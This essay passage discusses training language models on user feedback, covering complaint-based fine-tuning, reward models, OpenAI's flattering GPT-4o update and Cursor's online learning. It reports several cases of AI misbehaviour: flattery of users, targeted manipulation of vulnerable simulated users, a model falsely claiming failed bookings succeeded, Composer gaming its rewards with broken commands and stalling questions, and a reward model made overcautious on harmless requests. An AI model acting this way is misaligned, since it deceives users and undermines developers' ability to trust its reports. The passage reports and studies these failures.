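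People reveal more in what they type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model sort the programmers' messages by tone, and it found approval or annoyance in about 8% of them, with annoyance seven times as common as approval. The totals depend heavily on what researchers count. In WildChat, *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of conversations with more than one exchange, while *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000.

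A large company can make up for rare ratings with volume. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on 100,000 messages that had received hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. Volume doesn't fix the uneven spread of hearts, which clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users also often gave them when saying goodbye.

### Learning from complaints

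Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints in ordinary chats can improve a model. They collected requests where the user had seemed unhappy with the answer, then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers. They gave it the complaint along with the request for one version, and only the request for another. For comparison, they also used it to answer randomly chosen requests. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these answers at a time.

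MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. The table gives the results on both tests for WildChat data, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
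| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but worsened its answers to the harder ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. Praise was also unreliable, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were thanking the model for answering something it should have refused.

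Some of this noise came from the researchers' own method. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and when they checked it against conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback. It also missed almost two-thirds of the real feedback.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the bigger problem is how researchers score the results. They planted errors in good answers, such as a missing condition in a database command, then asked models to repair them with and without a simulated user's complaint. A strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86% of the errors without the complaint and 96% with it. A small model improved from 43% to 78%.

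With real complaints, the strong model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. But when only the repair that used the complaint worked, an AI judge preferred that repair just 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges, so their judges may have undervalued what users contributed.

The result for planted errors is convincing, but the result for real complaints is less reliable. The researchers used another AI model to rate whether each problem had been fixed, and its ratings agreed with a human check only slightly more often than chance. They also tested repairs to single answers, not training. Before testing, they discarded about half of the real complaints because these reflected one person's wishes. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found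 a fault that the model should correct for everyone.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid having to decide which messages are complaints. Their method has the model look back at its answer after reading the user's next message. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives the answer's $i$-th token before it sees the user's next message, and $q_i$ the probability that it gives the same token afterwards. Each token gets the score

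$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the woman with the broken boiler objects that her letter is too long. If the model gives a token in a polite opening phrase a probability of 0.20 without her objection in its context and 0.05 with it, the token's score is about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. If her next message has nothing to do with the letter, the probabilities should hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

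After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score for following instructions, which a program can check without an AI judge, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on a test of general helpfulness but lost about one on hard maths and coding questions. Ordinary chats can therefore improve a model without anyone rating its answers, though most of the gains are small.

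### 572 unfair complaints

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on WildChat users' reactions to a chatbot's answers. Some users had complained because the chatbot rightly refused to help with something harmful. The researchers used a language model to look for these cases and corrected the ratings of about 572 answers, or 0.3% of the total.

With the correction, the smaller of the two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without it. But the correction also made the model overcautious. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, fell from 97% to 72%. A developer who trains a model on users' complaints has to decide which ones to overrule, and a few hundred of those decisions can change how the model treats sensitive requests.

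Apart from refusals, the reward model did well for one trained without annotators' comparisons. On a test designed to catch models that are fooled by style, the larger version scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another common test it scored 86%, below most of the others. Peng and colleagues also used it to train a chatbot, which raised the chatbot's average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a reward model trained on preference pairs.

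The researchers also found that, among datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. A company that takes a few conversations from each of many people may therefore lose little by leaving out most of what its heaviest users type.

### The flattering update

OpenAI had a much larger failure with user feedback in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday the 25th. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

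Besides the extra reward signal from users' ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked good by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because OpenAI didn't publish a test that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

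User feedback also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have resolved the disagreement, and it released the update based on the users' reactions. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when users' reactions are good, and proposed an opt-in trial phase for people who want to give direct feedback.

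### Learning whom to manipulate

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a chatbot therapist that they felt drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the others rewarded it for sound advice.

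The model learned to use hints in users' backgrounds to identify those who would reward encouragement, and it encouraged only them. This happened even when they made up just 2% of users, so someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily have missed it. In another setting, the model's attempts to book tickets failed, and it learned to claim that they had succeeded because users couldn't see the error.

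The usual remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the manipulation, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations before training worked better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows that manipulation can arise but doesn't measure how often real users would cause it.

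*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. The researchers flagged those in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their decisions. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were much lower when users had already acted on the advice, which they often regretted, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Users therefore often give a thumbs-up before they can know whether the answer helped them, and some never find out.

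The study can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. It did find that companies can avoid making the problem worse. When the researchers used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 of Claude's replies, the rate of harmful influence didn't change much.

### Products trained on live use

Han and colleagues tried using heart reactions directly as a reward when training Meta's chatbot. They trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the hearts got, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

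| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason; farewells had been twice as likely as other messages to receive a heart. The reward model predicted very well which new chatbot would get more hearts, but it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

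Programming tools have better signals, because a programmer who keeps a suggestion usually has a practical reason. Cursor, a code editor, trains its suggestion tool on what people accept, as described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

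$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the tool should speak up only when $p$ is above a quarter. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two gives about the same number of accepted suggestions as before, with many fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that its edits survived in users' code 2.3% more often and that unhappy follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers had been discarding examples with broken commands. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers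 noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

GitHub used a similar argument when it announced that it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant by default from 24 April 2026. It said that training on data from employees of Microsoft, its owner, had led people to accept more suggestions in several programming languages, but it gave no figures. This supports the claim that real use improves a coding tool, but it is weaker support for including customers by default, because the improvement came from employees' data.

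### When people know someone is watching

Clearer notice would change the data if users reacted differently once they knew their conversations were used for training. WildChat suggests that many would react the same way. Its users agreed twice to share their conversations and still typed erotica and, in one case, a passport number. Some of Google's programmers occasionally swore at an assistant run by their own employer. But people who felt inhibited could have avoided WildChat, so its logs can't show what they would have held back.

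Evidence from outside chatbots suggests that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think they are being watched. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics lost readers after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Chatbot training is less frightening than government surveillance, but a prominent notice that conversations are used for training might still make people more guarded about illness or debt. The data would lose some detail, but users would be protecting themselves as companies already advise. A company could measure the effect by showing a reminder to a random group of users.

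People's reasons for using a chatbot also affect what their reactions mean. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with logs from Chatbot Arena, where visitors test models against each other. The Arena conversations were shorter and included more tasks that were odd or poorly defined. Praise in the Arena often followed a successful attempt to get a model to break its rules, whereas the requests that led to praise in WildChat were of higher quality than average.

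### Does pay buy care?

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that paying online workers more led them to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Paying chatbot users per rating could likewise produce more ratings but not better ones, because many of the extra ratings would come from people who previously hadn't cared enough to give one. A flat monthly credit would avoid this, because users wouldn't earn more by rating more responses.

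Paid workers can also hand the job to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the workers they hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. The title of a 2026 paper mentioned earlier, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, suggests that the problem is much smaller. The rate probably depends on the task, since choosing between two answers takes only a click, while writing a summary is tedious and easy to delegate.

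Companies get careful work from annotators partly by screening them and checking their work. That is harder with users, because often only the user knows what she wanted. Volunteers have less reason to cheat, and they have at least agreed to the task. For example, *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool that lets people donate their chats and rate either a whole conversation or, on some sites, each answer.

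| Who reacts | Strengths | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Users included by default | Real needs; great variety; reactions to the newest model | Few ratings; approval of flattery; complaints about proper refusals |
| Volunteers | Know what they are contributing to; no reason to fake | Few and unusual; may share only some chats |
| Paid users | The company can choose a balanced group and ask for reasons | May rush or use AI; may behave differently from at home |
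| Professional annotators | Follow instructions; can compare several answers and check facts | Expensive; have to guess what the user wanted |

After the GPT-4o update, the choice of Meta's developers to keep annotators' rankings as the main source of reward looks sensible.

### Can AI feedback replace users?

The case for collecting conversations by default is weaker if an AI model can supply the same judgements as users, as it can for many errors. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, including the user's complaint raised the small model's success rate by 35 percentage points but the strong model's by only nine. Newer models can probably find even more mistakes without help.

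AI judges are least accurate where users can add the most information. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of repairs, it chose the correct one 88% of the time if it could have fixed the error without the user's complaint, and 72% if it couldn't. No judge can determine facts that are missing from the text, such as whether the landlord fixed the boiler after getting the letter.

Users' requests are harder to replace than their reactions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on AI-written answers to randomly chosen requests gave the best results on the harder test, so the requests were useful even when the researchers ignored users' reactions. But a company may not need to collect conversations by default to get useful requests. The WildChat users whose conversations improved models in three of these studies had all agreed to share them, and GitHub reported gains from Microsoft employees'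 data.

Donated logs don't suit Cursor's method, which needs fresh reactions to the current model because reactions to an older version are a poor guide to what the new one should change. Rare signals also require a lot of traffic. If only a fifth of users opted in and they behaved like everyone else, Meta would need about 500 million messages across its service, rather than 100 million, to collect the same 100,000 hearts. Meta already has more chats than it can use, so it could probably manage. A start-up with a small fraction of that traffic might not, so the argument from need is strongest for companies much smaller than those that usually make it.
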